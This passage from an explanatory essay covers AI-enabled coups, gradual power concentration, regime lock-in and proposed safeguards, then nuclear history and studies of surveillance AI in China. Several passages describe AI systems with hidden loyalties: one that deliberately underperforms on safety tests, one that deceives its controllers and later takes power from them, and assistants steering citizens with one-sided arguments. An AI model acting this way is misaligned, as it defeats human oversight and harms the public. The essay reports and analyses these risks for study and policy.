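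Davidson is less sure that a head of state could seize power through exclusive access alone. Doing so might require a superintelligence that could quickly design and build a secret army. He also expects AI to become good at political strategy later than at coding or mathematics, because developers can check a program automatically but can't quickly find out whether a plan to outmanoeuvre a parliament would have worked.

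Davidson told AXRP that he would put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up". To illustrate, he supposed that two uncertain steps each had a 40% chance, which gives 16% for both. He added that the figure should perhaps be higher because either a company or the government could attempt a coup.

### Losing power without a coup

People could also lose political power even if every institution stayed in place. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* describes how economic change and control of information could lead to this, with or without an illegal seizure of power.

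AI could also concentrate power through the economy. Governments now have a financial reason to keep their citizens healthy and educated, because healthy, educated people work and pay taxes. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would lose that reason and might mainly serve those companies. Hadshar also considers a company or country that keeps a monopoly on advanced AI and outgrows everyone else for long enough to own nearly everything. It could then bypass governments without breaking any law, though she thinks many complications make this scenario less likely.

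In her invented example, a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. Fearing China, the US government puts all American AI development under a secret council, and Apex supplies the council's advisers, security and data analysis. When the president tries to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the country's AI computing power, the council's economic models predict that blocking it would cause a collapse, and the attempt fails. Citizens who ask their own AI assistants about the merger get persuasive arguments for it. By 2035 a few executives shape every major decision, although nobody has staged a coup.

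In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes elections in which people vote for whoever offers them the most material benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Voters accept this because they are getting richer.

This scenario's weak point is its assumption that voters need economic power to keep political power. Pensioners can't go on strike and many pay little tax, but politicians compete for their support because they vote. A majority could also vote to tax or break up the AI companies. The oligarchs would therefore need to control what voters believed or prevent elected governments from acting against them. Gradual change and an illegal seizure of power may then be parts of one process. *New 80k problem profile* similarly argues that it is hard for a single person to end up in charge without seizing power, but that the best time to prevent this may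 be earlier, while checks and balances are only eroding.

### What speed adds

Much of this risk depends on the level of technology rather than the speed of progress. An army that obeys one person is dangerous whether it took five years to build or fifty. But faster progress can widen the gap between a leader and everyone else, and give courts and voters less time to respond.

Suppose two companies are three months apart. The leader automates its research and begins to advance at ten times the ordinary pace. By the time its rival does the same three months later, the leader has made progress that would ordinarily take two and a half years. The technological gap between them is now ten times as large, although the rival is still only three months behind in time.

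The table applies this calculation to other delays. It shows how much ordinary progress would occur during each delay at twice the usual pace, METR's central estimate for Anthropic in 2026, and at a hypothetical ten times the usual pace.

| Period | Progress at twice the pace | Progress at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| A three-month lead over a rival | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| Six months between a model's internal use and its release | 1 year | 5 years |
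| A two-year term in the US House of Representatives | 4 years | 20 years |

Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of AI progress in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. Three years is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

A lead of this kind may not last. If the leader reached a limit it could not get past, its rival would catch up three months later. The leader would have to use its advantage within those months, or extend it by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their work. Hacking and persuasion might work that quickly, but building an army of robots probably would not, because factories take much longer to construct.

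Courts, elections and legislatures would mostly keep their old pace. At the tenfold rate, an 18-month lawsuit would span 15 years of ordinary progress, and the ruling might concern a system that nobody used any more. Some institutions can act faster. A judge can issue an emergency order within days, but only if someone knows what to ask for.

Few people would have that knowledge, because only insiders understand the newest systems until companies release them. In April 2025, when Forethought published its report, companies did not have to tell the public what their internal models could do. A system with a hidden loyalty could also follow instructions to do badly on safety tests, so that outsiders underestimated it. Legislators would then be making rules for technology several years out of date.

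### How a regime could become permanent

Rulers have lost power because they died, lost the support of their subordinates, or fell to rebels or foreign rivals. AI might help a regime with each of these problems. According to Forethought, coup leaders could replace even their closest allies with AI systems and use those systems to pursue their goals long into the future.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman develop this idea, arguing that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals indefinitely and to build institutions that competently pursued them for millions of years or more. Human institutions drift because each generation interprets its instructions differently. An AI system can store exact copies of the original instructions, or of an earlier version of itself, in many places. If one copy changed, the system could compare it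 with the others and restore the original. It could also consult a stored model about what the founder had wanted. A ruler's goals could then survive without an heir, avoiding the succession problem that Caplan thought had limited earlier tyrannies.

The authors describe what might be technically possible, but a real regime would also need to control its AI, protect its computers and have no rival strong enough to destroy it. A coup in the country leading AI development might meet the last condition if that lead allowed it to dominate other countries, but a coup in a minor country would not. Davidson adds that a dictator could force AI companies to charge foreigners extortionate prices, whereas competition between the companies would otherwise keep prices down.

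Caplan also expected a closed society to fall behind freer ones. Davidson suggests that a dictator could avoid this by keeping markets and letting businesses make their own decisions, while putting loyal AI systems wherever important political decisions are made. He has not examined this idea in detail.

Faster AI progress shortens the period in which people can still reverse a seizure of power. If a new ruler needed human soldiers and officials for ten more years, they could change their minds during that time, as happened in Ghana. If automating their work took six months, most of them might lose their influence before they understood what the ruler intended.

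### Why power might spread instead

Control of AI could spread beyond a few groups. Forethought reports that a dataset of the most expensive AI models includes four groups between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty after 2020. Because the computing power needed to match a given model keeps falling, smaller groups can often catch up with the leaders within a year or two. Thieves may also copy a model. Hadshar adds that competition could give consumers ever better systems, reducing differences in ability between people, and that AI might make government more transparent or allow more direct democracy.

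Whether this would protect people depends on why the followers lag behind. If they are waiting for cheaper methods, faster research will shorten the lag by producing those methods sooner. If they are waiting for chips and power stations, the lag may remain a year while the leader moves ten times as fast, and access to older models may then provide little protection against someone with the newest one. Forethought thinks the forces that concentrate AI development are stronger than those that spread it, mainly because training the best models keeps getting more expensive.

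AI may also make dictators less secure. One disloyal human guard does not usually mean that the others are disloyal. But if every robot guard used the same software, a supplier, foreign spy or ambitious official who found a flaw could take over all of them at once. Dictatorships may be worse than democracies at finding such flaws because they have fewer independent courts, journalists and opposition politicians to look for them. An AI system trained on officials' flattering reports would also repeat their errors.

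In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that as states come to rely on autonomous AI systems for policing, defence and administration, they lose the ability to hold that power to account, and that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as democracies. Law controls people by classifying their actions as legal or illegal and punishing those who break it, but an autonomous AI system is not a legal person and punishment does not deter it. However, a government can still imprison the system's developers or disconnect the data centre. Veitch's argument is more convincing once a state depends on the system so heavily that switching it off would bring the government to a halt.

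Even if AI weakened dictators, their people would not necessarily become freer, since whoever took over the robot guards could become the next dictator. Davidson thinks AI is more likely to strengthen existing autocrats. He says rulers in countries such as China and Russia have already removed many of the checks that an American president would have to overcome.

Rulers might also fail to control their own systems. In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan suggested that this risk could deter a company from attempting a coup, because a company that had taught an AI system to hide its loyalty would have reason to wonder whether the system was deceiving it too. Davidson replied that a company willing to sell the system widely would already have accepted much of that risk. But he agreed that plotters would need to get their AI into the armed forces faster than a cautious company would, so those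 who took the danger seriously might hold back. If plotters were wrongly confident that they controlled the AI, the coup could succeed at first, and the AI might later take power from them.

Slower progress would not necessarily keep power dispersed. A leader who removes checks gradually, as in Venezuela, does not need a sudden advance in technology. More time can also help those already in charge place supporters in the courts, learn to use new surveillance tools and buy smaller competitors. If a government slowed AI by licensing only existing companies, it would protect them from newcomers that might otherwise overtake them. A slowdown disperses power only if other institutions use the time to improve their oversight.

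### Safeguards and what they assume

Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. No single person should be able to command enough autonomous weapons to stage one. For example, junior officers could each control a small group of weapons, or orders to a large group could require approval from several people. Each weapon could also have a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgment.

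These rules assume that the law is clear and worth enforcing. A leader who controls the legislature can change the law before giving the order. Filan raised the opposite problem, that good changes are sometimes illegal. The United States began with an unlawful break from Britain, which an army of law-abiding robots might have prevented. Davidson accepted that AI systems loyal to today's law could lock in too much. Judges could settle unclear cases, but a court whose rulings the robots always obeyed could itself seize power. The AI could instead predict what the judges would decide in good faith, but developers would then have to define good faith.

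Buying AI systems from several companies would make hidden loyalties less dangerous. One company's system could operate a robot while another's had the power to shut it down, and each company could inspect the others' models. This works only if the companies have similar abilities, do not conspire, and did not build their systems from the same compromised model. It would work less well if one company had a large lead or if all development were merged into one national project, though merging could reduce the pressure to race and make theft harder. Davidson thinks a carefully designed national project could be safer than the weak oversight of 2025, but he would prefer several regulated projects.

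Sharing access would prevent one group from having the best systems to itself, but it could also help people who wanted to build a weapon. Forethought therefore proposes different access for each ability. Most political strategy tools could be public. Hacking tools would go first to the people who protect critical computer systems, while several branches of government would oversee military research without sharing it widely. This plan assumes that the overseers are independent of one another, have the technical skill to understand the research, and can keep it secret.

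A powerful leader could still abolish many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that some, such as restrictions written into a contract and enforced by software, would be hard to remove without another party's consent. It also argues that even powerful people have a reason to accept limits while they don't know who would win a struggle for control. That reason weakens once one of them has a clear lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise urges governments to set up institutions before AI progress accelerates, because agreements to share power may be impossible afterwards.

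Forethought designed its safeguards for democracies, where legislatures, courts and companies can refuse a leader's demands. Davidson admits that preventing a stronger dictatorship in already autocratic countries sometimes feels "a bit hopeless". Democracies could refuse to sell them the most powerful AI, but he expects this would only delay the problem until China developed its own and sold it to other autocracies.

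## The historical record: earlier technologies, liberty and disaster

Democracies have tried once before to keep a decisive technology from a rival dictatorship. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Nuclear weapons are also the closest thing in history to a technology that could end civilization, so their history is relevant to both the claim about catastrophe and the claim about authoritarian control. The history of more ordinary inventions, such as radio, is relevant mainly to the claim about control.

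### The risk before modern technology

Judging how much danger technology has added requires knowing how much existed before. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used only the length of time humans have survived to calculate a ceiling on the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes, including unidentified ones. If the yearly risk is μ, the chance of surviving for *t* years is e^(−μt). Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. With a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. With a risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so a higher risk is unlikely but not absurd. If the count starts two million years ago, with the first members of the genus *Homo*, the same one-in-ten standard gives a ceiling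 of 1 in 870,000 a year.

Survivors will always find that their ancestors survived, which could make this calculation understate the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this bias with models in which humans need some time before they can study their own past. If the risk were very high, the few who lived to do so would be those who had developed unusually fast, and they would look back on a short history. A long history is therefore evidence of low risk, unless fast development was practically impossible. The researchers doubt that it was, because art and advanced tools had appeared in parts of Africa by 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

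A risk of 1 in 870,000 a year adds up to about 0.01% over a century. This weakens the argument that humanity urgently needs better technology to protect itself from asteroids and volcanoes. It also means that if today's risk is anywhere near the 0.1% a year that Trammell and Aschenbrenner assumed in their simulation, people have created nearly all of it.

The ceiling does not cover dangers that earlier humans never faced, for which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer only a rough comparison. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, his lower figure would imply a risk of about 1 in 3,000 for that year, over four times the most cautious natural ceiling. But this estimate rests on Kennedy's impression and an assumed chance of extinction. *Extinction of the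 human species* also points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across very different environments and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

### Nuclear errors and near misses

Castle Bravo, the 1954 bomb test whose designers misjudged the lithium, also went wrong when the wind changed and carried fallout over inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands (Wellerstein, 2014, *Castle Bravo at 60*). The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. American officials had poor data on how far fallout from such a bomb would travel. They had exploded a 10.4-megaton bomb in 1952, but the wind blew north over open sea, and they mapped only the small amount of fallout that went south.

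A slower programme might have prevented the second problem. Officials already knew that fallout travels downwind and needed only time and ships to measure it. Delay would have helped less with the lithium problem, because the designers did not suspect there was anything to check.

Errors in operating the weapons could have had far worse results. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo, surfaced with exhausted batteries among the American forces hunting it. The National Security Archive (2022), which publishes declassified documents, describes planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, with searchlights and cannon fire. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the same brigade, said that B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the crew to prepare the nuclear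 torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He calmed Savitsky down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

Ketov was not on the submarine. Arkhipov, who was, gave only one known public account, in 1997. He said that the captain *could* have dived and believed himself at war, but he did not mention an order to use the torpedo or his own part in preventing it. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) notes that on some accounts the submarine was never close to launching.

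A better-documented false alarm occurred on 3 June 1980, when a display at the US Strategic Air Command suddenly showed 200 incoming missiles, according to a declassified account published by the National Security Archive. No other command centre showed any, but in less than two minutes Strategic Air Command told bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start their engines. A worn-out 46-cent computer circuit had caused the alarm. By the end of the month, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had issued new procedures for confirming such warnings before forces moved. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) reports that, after another false alarm in November 1979, officials said they had treated the warning sceptically and had not thought it urgent enough to notify top leaders.

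How alarming these incidents are depends on how many further mistakes it would have taken to start a war. Lewis and Pelopidas (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, give much of the credit for avoiding nuclear use to luck and to individuals who disobeyed protocol. They found at least 13 cases of near-use since 1962, according to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals 13 ‘disturbing’ nuclear near-misses*. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, replies that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis, despite innumerable later crises and wars involving nuclear-armed states. Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents but declined to estimate a probability from them, because experts disagree about how close each one came. The political scientist Andrew Bennett observes that governments keep some cases secret, so the known ones can set only a lower bound on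 the risk.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, but that doesn't settle the argument either, because the record is consistent with a wide range of annual risks. If the chance of nuclear war had been 0.1% a year, the world would have had about a 92% chance of avoiding one for that long. At 1% a year, the chance would have been about 44%, and at 3%, about 8%. Eighty-one years is far too short for the reasoning that worked for natural extinction, which needed a record of hundreds of thousands of years. The nuclear record is even weaker as evidence about extinction, since only survivors can look back on it.

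Most of these near misses are examples of state risk, which did not depend on how quickly scientists had developed the missiles. They are therefore better evidence that a *level* of technology can be dangerous than that a fast *rate* of progress is. The missiles' own speed did matter, because it left commanders only minutes to decide, as von Neumann had anticipated in 1955. People also learned from experience, as shown by the 1980 procedures and the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban crisis. As Manheim warns, they would have had less time to learn if new weapons had kept arriving.

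### Control after 1945

According to *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), many people at the start of the nuclear age feared that the world would soon fall into nuclear war unless nuclear weapons were banned or put under international control. If fear of catastrophe leads to authoritarian control, the effect should be visible in the years after Hiroshima.

The most ambitious response came from the United States. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned and existing bombs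 destroyed first, and it refused to give up its veto. In December ten members of the commission voted for the plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan was never carried out because it needed Soviet agreement.

The Baruch Plan would have created something close to the global authority Bostrom describes, though its inspectors would have monitored the nuclear industry rather than the whole population. It failed within two years of Hiroshima, when the fear was recent and only one country had the weapon. This counts against Thiel's view that fear will persuade people to accept a world state, because governments feared one another more than they feared the bomb. But this is only one case. Two bombs dropped on one country may not have frightened other governments enough, and a nuclear war between great powers might have changed their minds.

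Control within countries went further. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a new civilian commission in charge of nuclear development and gave the government ownership of nearly all material that could fuel a bomb. It also created a category of "restricted data", which covered how to make nuclear weapons, produce their fuel and use that fuel for power. Such information was secret from the moment it existed, even if no official had classified it. The government interpreted this as applying even to information a private citizen had worked out alone. Anyone who disclosed restricted data intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The Federal Bureau of Investigation investigated the character, associations and loyalty of the commission's employees.

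Some of these powers have lasted, as opponents of safety controls would predict. The category of restricted data still exists. In 1979 the government used it to obtain a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case only after similar information had appeared elsewhere. The secrecy also did not preserve the American monopoly for long, partly because spies had already passed on the design of the atomic bomb.

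Still, Americans could remove their government. They voted the president's party out of office in 1952, and two years later Congress relaxed the act so that private companies could build reactors. Britain and France also built bombs and kept holding competitive elections. The Soviet programme relied on forced labour and closed cities, but Stalin's dictatorship was already two decades old. South Africa dismantled its few bombs shortly before it ended white minority rule. Nuclear weapons did not clearly turn a democracy into a tyranny in any of these countries.

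Nuclear weapons shifted power within democracies. An American president can order a nuclear strike without the consent of Congress or the courts, because the weapons are so fast that there might be only minutes to respond after a warning of attack. No later government has taken this power away from the president.

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, public anger over Castle Bravo contributed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. Countries could detect such tests from a distance, so checking compliance did not require watching individuals or entering another country. The treaty left out underground tests, partly because the two superpowers could not agree on inspections inside their borders. It is evidence that states can restrict a dangerous activity without a world government, at least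 where violations are easy to detect.

Governments could control the bomb by guarding a few materials and factories, so it is uncertain how much of this would carry over to a weapon that ordinary people could make at home. We also have no second world to study that adopted the Baruch Plan or did without the Atomic Energy Act, so we cannot know whether the secrecy prevented disasters, or whether stronger international control would have led to tyranny.

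### Technology and liberty over three centuries

Nuclear weapons are unusual, and the broad trend in technology over a longer period looks more favourable to freedom. Tucker (2024), a former Bank of England official, argues in *The fragile equilibrium of technology, liberty and power* (Engelsberg Ideas) that technological progress and liberalism reinforced each other for three centuries. Stable laws and open societies gave people reasons to invest, and new technology spread wealth beyond a small elite.

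His central claim is that new technology usually made it easier for people to resist their rulers. Firearms are the clearest example. Trade created a merchant class that could demand rights. Individual factory workers had little bargaining power, but together they could press for group rights and later for the vote.

Tucker fears that this partnership is ending. Online networks tend to produce a single dominant company, which could use its wealth to buy political power. Office jobs, which created a large class of reliable voters, are disappearing. Surveillance may be the most direct threat, since the state, with its monopoly of force, is best placed to combine information about everything people do. He cites research on China which found that surveillance reduces protest and that protest leads the government to invest in more surveillance technology.

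The three-century trend has large exceptions. The cotton gin, a 1790s machine that separates cotton fibre from seed, made cotton farming far more profitable in the American South. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. Steamships and machine guns helped European states conquer much of Africa while those states were extending the vote at home. Germany was among the world's most technologically advanced countries when it became a dictatorship in the twentieth century.

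Causation is also hard to establish. Tucker believes that free institutions and invention reinforced each other, but a third factor such as trade may have driven both. His account of the mechanism is more useful than the trend, because one can ask whether each technology helps people resist their rulers. The cotton gin did not, since it made planters richer without giving any power to the people they enslaved.

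### Radio in Germany

Some technologies can help or hinder authoritarian movements, depending on who controls them. German radio is a rare case in which researchers can observe this directly. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares areas with better and worse access to radio during the 1920s and 1930s. When the democratic Weimar government introduced pro-government political news, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with better access.

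Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the stations began to broadcast Nazi propaganda. In the last competitive election, five weeks later, the effect of radio reversed. The technology and most of the listeners were the same, but someone else controlled the broadcasts. The comparison is not perfect, because the Nazis were also arresting and intimidating their opponents in those weeks. But they did this in areas with and without good reception, so it cannot easily explain the difference between those areas.

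Adena and colleagues also found that radio later helped the Nazis recruit party members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. The broadcasts were most effective where antisemitism had long been strong and backfired where it had historically been weak.

These results give some support to the fear that an authoritarian government could inherit ready-made tools of control. Germany's democracy had used radio against extremists, including the Nazis, and the government had brought broadcasting fully under state control in 1932. The Nazis could therefore use it as soon as they took office, without having to build or seize a network of private stations. The results don't suggest that radio caused the dictatorship, since Hitler was already chancellor when he gained control of it.

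### The Stasi and the cost of watching people

Before computers could process speech and text, close surveillance took an enormous number of people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and some 189,000 informers in a country of about 16.4 million. That is about one employee for every 180 people, or one employee or informer for every 60. The staff included foreign intelligence officers and an armed guard regiment, so not all of them spied on East Germans. At the same ratios, surveillance of today's world population would take around 45 million staff and 95 million informers.

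Not every dictatorship has needed such numbers. The Gestapo, Nazi Germany's secret police, had far fewer officers than the Stasi for a much larger population, partly because so many ordinary people reported their neighbours. The Stasi could not rely on people being as willing, and recruited informers through persuasion, favours and blackmail. Any informer might lie, leave things out or warn a friend, and someone had to read their reports. The surviving Stasi files fill about 111 kilometres of shelves.

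Even this did not save the regime. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces did not fire on them. The Soviet Union, whose troops had crushed an East German uprising in 1953, did not intervene. The Berlin Wall opened a month later, and in January 1990 demonstrators entered the Stasi's headquarters. The Stasi knew a good deal about the opposition, but this was of little use once the people with guns were unwilling to act on it. Software could now do the work of most of the informers and clerks, but a regime would still need people with guns unless it had the obedient robots that Davidson describes.

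## Statistical studies: what digital and AI tools have done for rulers

The Stasi depended on huge numbers of informers, but Chinese police can now buy software that picks a face out of a crowd. Researchers can use records of those purchases to estimate what rulers gain from the software. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) concluded that facial recognition helps China's government suppress unrest and that the government's purchases help companies develop better AI, so autocracy and innovation can strengthen each other.

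### Protests and purchases in China

The researchers took their records of unrest from GDELT, a database of events in news reports from around the world, which contained 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They searched 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition software. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of these contracts. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

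They compared China's prefectures, administrative areas below the province level, from one quarter to the next. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure typically varies, security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Given the averages in the paper, that is roughly 0.7 more contracts after 18 additional incidents. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back.

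This could still be a coincidence, since a fast-growing city might have both more labour disputes and more money for police technology. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether protests were the cause. Suppose protests are breaking out across China and people in two similar cities are ready to join, but a thunderstorm keeps them at home in one city. The storm has nothing to do with either city's budget or long-term plans. If police in the dry city then buy more facial recognition than police in the stormy one, the protest is probably the reason.

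The researchers started with 18 weather measurements, including rainfall, wind and visibility. An algorithm chose the combinations that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. When they counted only the unrest that these combinations predicted, the effect on purchases rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. But the method divides the data at random, and the result depends on the division. Across 100 divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, which is close to the result of the simple comparison and probably a better guide than the higher figures.

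Weather could also affect purchases in other ways, for instance if a flood reduced tax revenue. But adjusting for local income and government revenue made little difference, and weather predicted purchases only when the researchers combined it with unrest elsewhere. The evidence that unrest leads Chinese police to buy this technology is therefore fairly strong.

### Did the software reduce unrest?

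It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest. Police buy facial recognition where they expect unrest, so places with more of it may also have more unrest. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot directly estimate the effect". They instead tested whether there was less unrest during weather that usually brings people onto the streets in places where the police already owned more facial recognition.

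When the stock of police software was one standard deviation larger, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. This estimate is imprecise. The standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 2% to 54% in the version that adjusts for the most local conditions. An equivalent increase in the combined stock of software and high-resolution cameras reduced the effect by more than half, but cameras without the software did not suppress unrest.

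Unlike the weather, the software was not distributed at random, so a prefecture that bought a lot of it might also have been better governed, or more repressive in other ways. Facial recognition bought by public banks, hospitals and schools made no detectable difference, so a general enthusiasm for technology probably doesn't explain the result. Past unrest and the career prospects of local leaders did not explain it either, and adjusting for police hiring left it almost unchanged. Some other differences, such as the number of informers, could still explain it.

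Purchases are also an indirect measure of use, because the police may have bought a system and then used it mainly to catch thieves, or hardly at all. Changes in staffing suggest that they did use it. A year after buying the software, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. The measure of unrest is indirect too, because a prefecture that is good at stopping protests may also be good at keeping them out of the news. But the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how likely officials are to censor them, so censorship probably does not explain the whole effect.

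Even if the estimate is right, a drop in local protests does not necessarily make the regime more secure. The Chinese government was not close to falling during these years, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that its stability depends mainly on AI.

### What the contracts did for the companies

The study also examined innovation. Chinese companies must register new software with a ministry, so the researchers could count each company's products before and after it won its first government contract. They treated a police contract as politically motivated if the prefecture had experienced above-average unrest in the previous quarter. Two years after winning a politically motivated contract, a company had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. The table shows how the estimate changes with the method.

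| Comparison | All software | For governments | For commercial customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With companies that won no such contract | 10.7 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| The same, using unrest predicted from the weather | 9.3 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| With companies whose first contract, also after unrest, was with another kind of agency | 9.8 | 2.2 | 5.5 |

One likely reason for the increase is that a company working for the police may gain access to enormous amounts of surveillance video, which it can use to train software for shops as well as for governments. The companies also wrote more tools for storing and managing large amounts of data. They became about three times as likely to start exporting, though few did.

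The result of the last comparison is less secure than some of the others. When the researchers adjust for company size and contract value, the increase falls from 9.8 products to 4.0, with a margin of error that includes zero. They argue that this adjustment may remove part of the real effect, since money from the contract could pay for innovation. They also describe the products as mostly small improvements. They studied only facial recognition, so they could not tell whether it drew talent away from other fields.

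The results count against the old view that autocracies inevitably fall behind in technology, though Beraja told MIT News, in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, that they do not contradict research linking democracy to faster growth. The results also do not show that repression speeds up innovation overall. The feedback may also be weaker than the name "AI-tocracy" suggests. Police buy software after unrest and the software reduces unrest, so each successful purchase should reduce the reason for the next one. The cycle can continue only if governments also buy for other reasons, which they may well do, since purchases by security agencies rose steadily from 2013.

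### Arrests and public services

Fewer protests could mean that people are afraid to join in, or that police have already arrested the organisers. *AI-tocracy* does not measure arrests, but *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) does, for an earlier generation of technology. Xu starts from the premise that citizens under any dictatorship hide their opinions, so the government doesn't know which of them are determined opponents. If it can't identify them, it has to keep everyone fairly content, for instance by paying for hospitals and pensions. Digital surveillance helps the government find and arrest opponents, so it can spend less on everyone else.

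Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield, a police system that began with internet monitoring, databases of residents, and identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist booked a train to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. The Ministry of Public Security introduced the system in some places earlier than others, which let Xu compare them.

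By 2005 about 40 of China's 320 or so prefectures had finished the first phase. Counties in those prefectures then increased their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 11.6% more than counties elsewhere. A method that allows for the possibility that places already spending heavily on repression got the system first gives 3.6%. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower limits. Both depend on which prefectures finished early, and Xu inferred this from a list of those the ministry had honoured for excellent work. An ambitious police force might have won the award and a larger budget even if the system had changed nothing.

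The second phase added street cameras, which 660 pilot counties received in three waves. Xu measured arrests with a US congressional commission's database of political prisoners, which lists 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017. Pilot counties each detained about 0.1 more people a year than other counties, when the average was 0.13. That is nearly a doubling, but it amounts to only about 60 more known detentions a year across all the pilot counties. The result does not depend on Tibet, Xinjiang or Beijing, where repression is heaviest. The database surely misses many cases, especially those that nobody outside China hears about.

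Public services changed roughly as Xu's theory predicts. Counties that had completed the first-phase system spent about 29 million yuan more on security and 31 million yuan less on welfare than other counties. Their welfare spending still grew, but more slowly. Counties that piloted the street cameras had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than expected, but the number of welfare centres and schoolchildren did not change noticeably. These counties also produced less grain. Xu attributes this to lower government investment in farming, but faster urban growth in the counties chosen for cameras could also have reduced the harvest.

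By 2017 the difference in arrests had disappeared. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that surveillance makes ordinary citizens in China follow rules because they watch themselves and one another, but that the effect weakens as they get used to surveillance and reconsider the risk of disobeying. Xu's later research, summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), nevertheless found that digital surveillance discourages people from taking part in politics. According to the summary, it can expand quickly without much resistance because people hardly notice it.

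All of these results come from China, whose government had money, a large technology industry and detailed records of its population before it bought facial recognition. A poorer dictatorship could buy the same cameras but lack the records to match faces to names, or enough trained staff to act on the alerts. *How authoritarianism transforms*, which proposes a framework for research on digital dictatorship, calls for more comparisons and case studies.

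### Surveillance AI for export

After studying China in *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) examined international sales in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They collected data on 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, mostly from company websites and news reports. The deals involved facial recognition and related systems, such as Huawei's "safe city" project in Laos. Sellers came from 36 countries and buyers from 136. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

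To find out whether China specialises in this technology, the researchers compared surveillance AI exports with exports of other advanced products, such as robots and genomic equipment. After adjusting for distance and the size of each economy, they found that a given trading partner was about 12 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China than to buy another advanced product from China, whereas for other exporting countries it was about 36 points less likely.

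China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, relative to its sales of other advanced technology. American exports had no such bias. Counting all exporters, though, the average mature democracy made 18.2 deals to buy surveillance AI, compared with 8.5 for the average autocracy or weak democracy, partly because democracies tend to be richer.

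Autocracies and weak democracies also imported more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. Their imports had not been rising beforehand, and there was no similar increase in their imports of other Chinese technology or in purchases by mature democracies. The governments were therefore probably responding to the unrest, as Chinese police did.

It is much less certain that the imports then strengthened those governments. Elections became less free or less fair in the same periods, for instance because the government harassed the opposition. But a ruler who has decided to crush the opposition may both buy cameras and rig the next election, so the cameras might not have caused the decline. The researchers describe the purchases as part of a wider effort to consolidate control. Companies may also keep embarrassing sales quiet, although leaving out American exports did not change the comparisons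 much.

### The same tools in democracies

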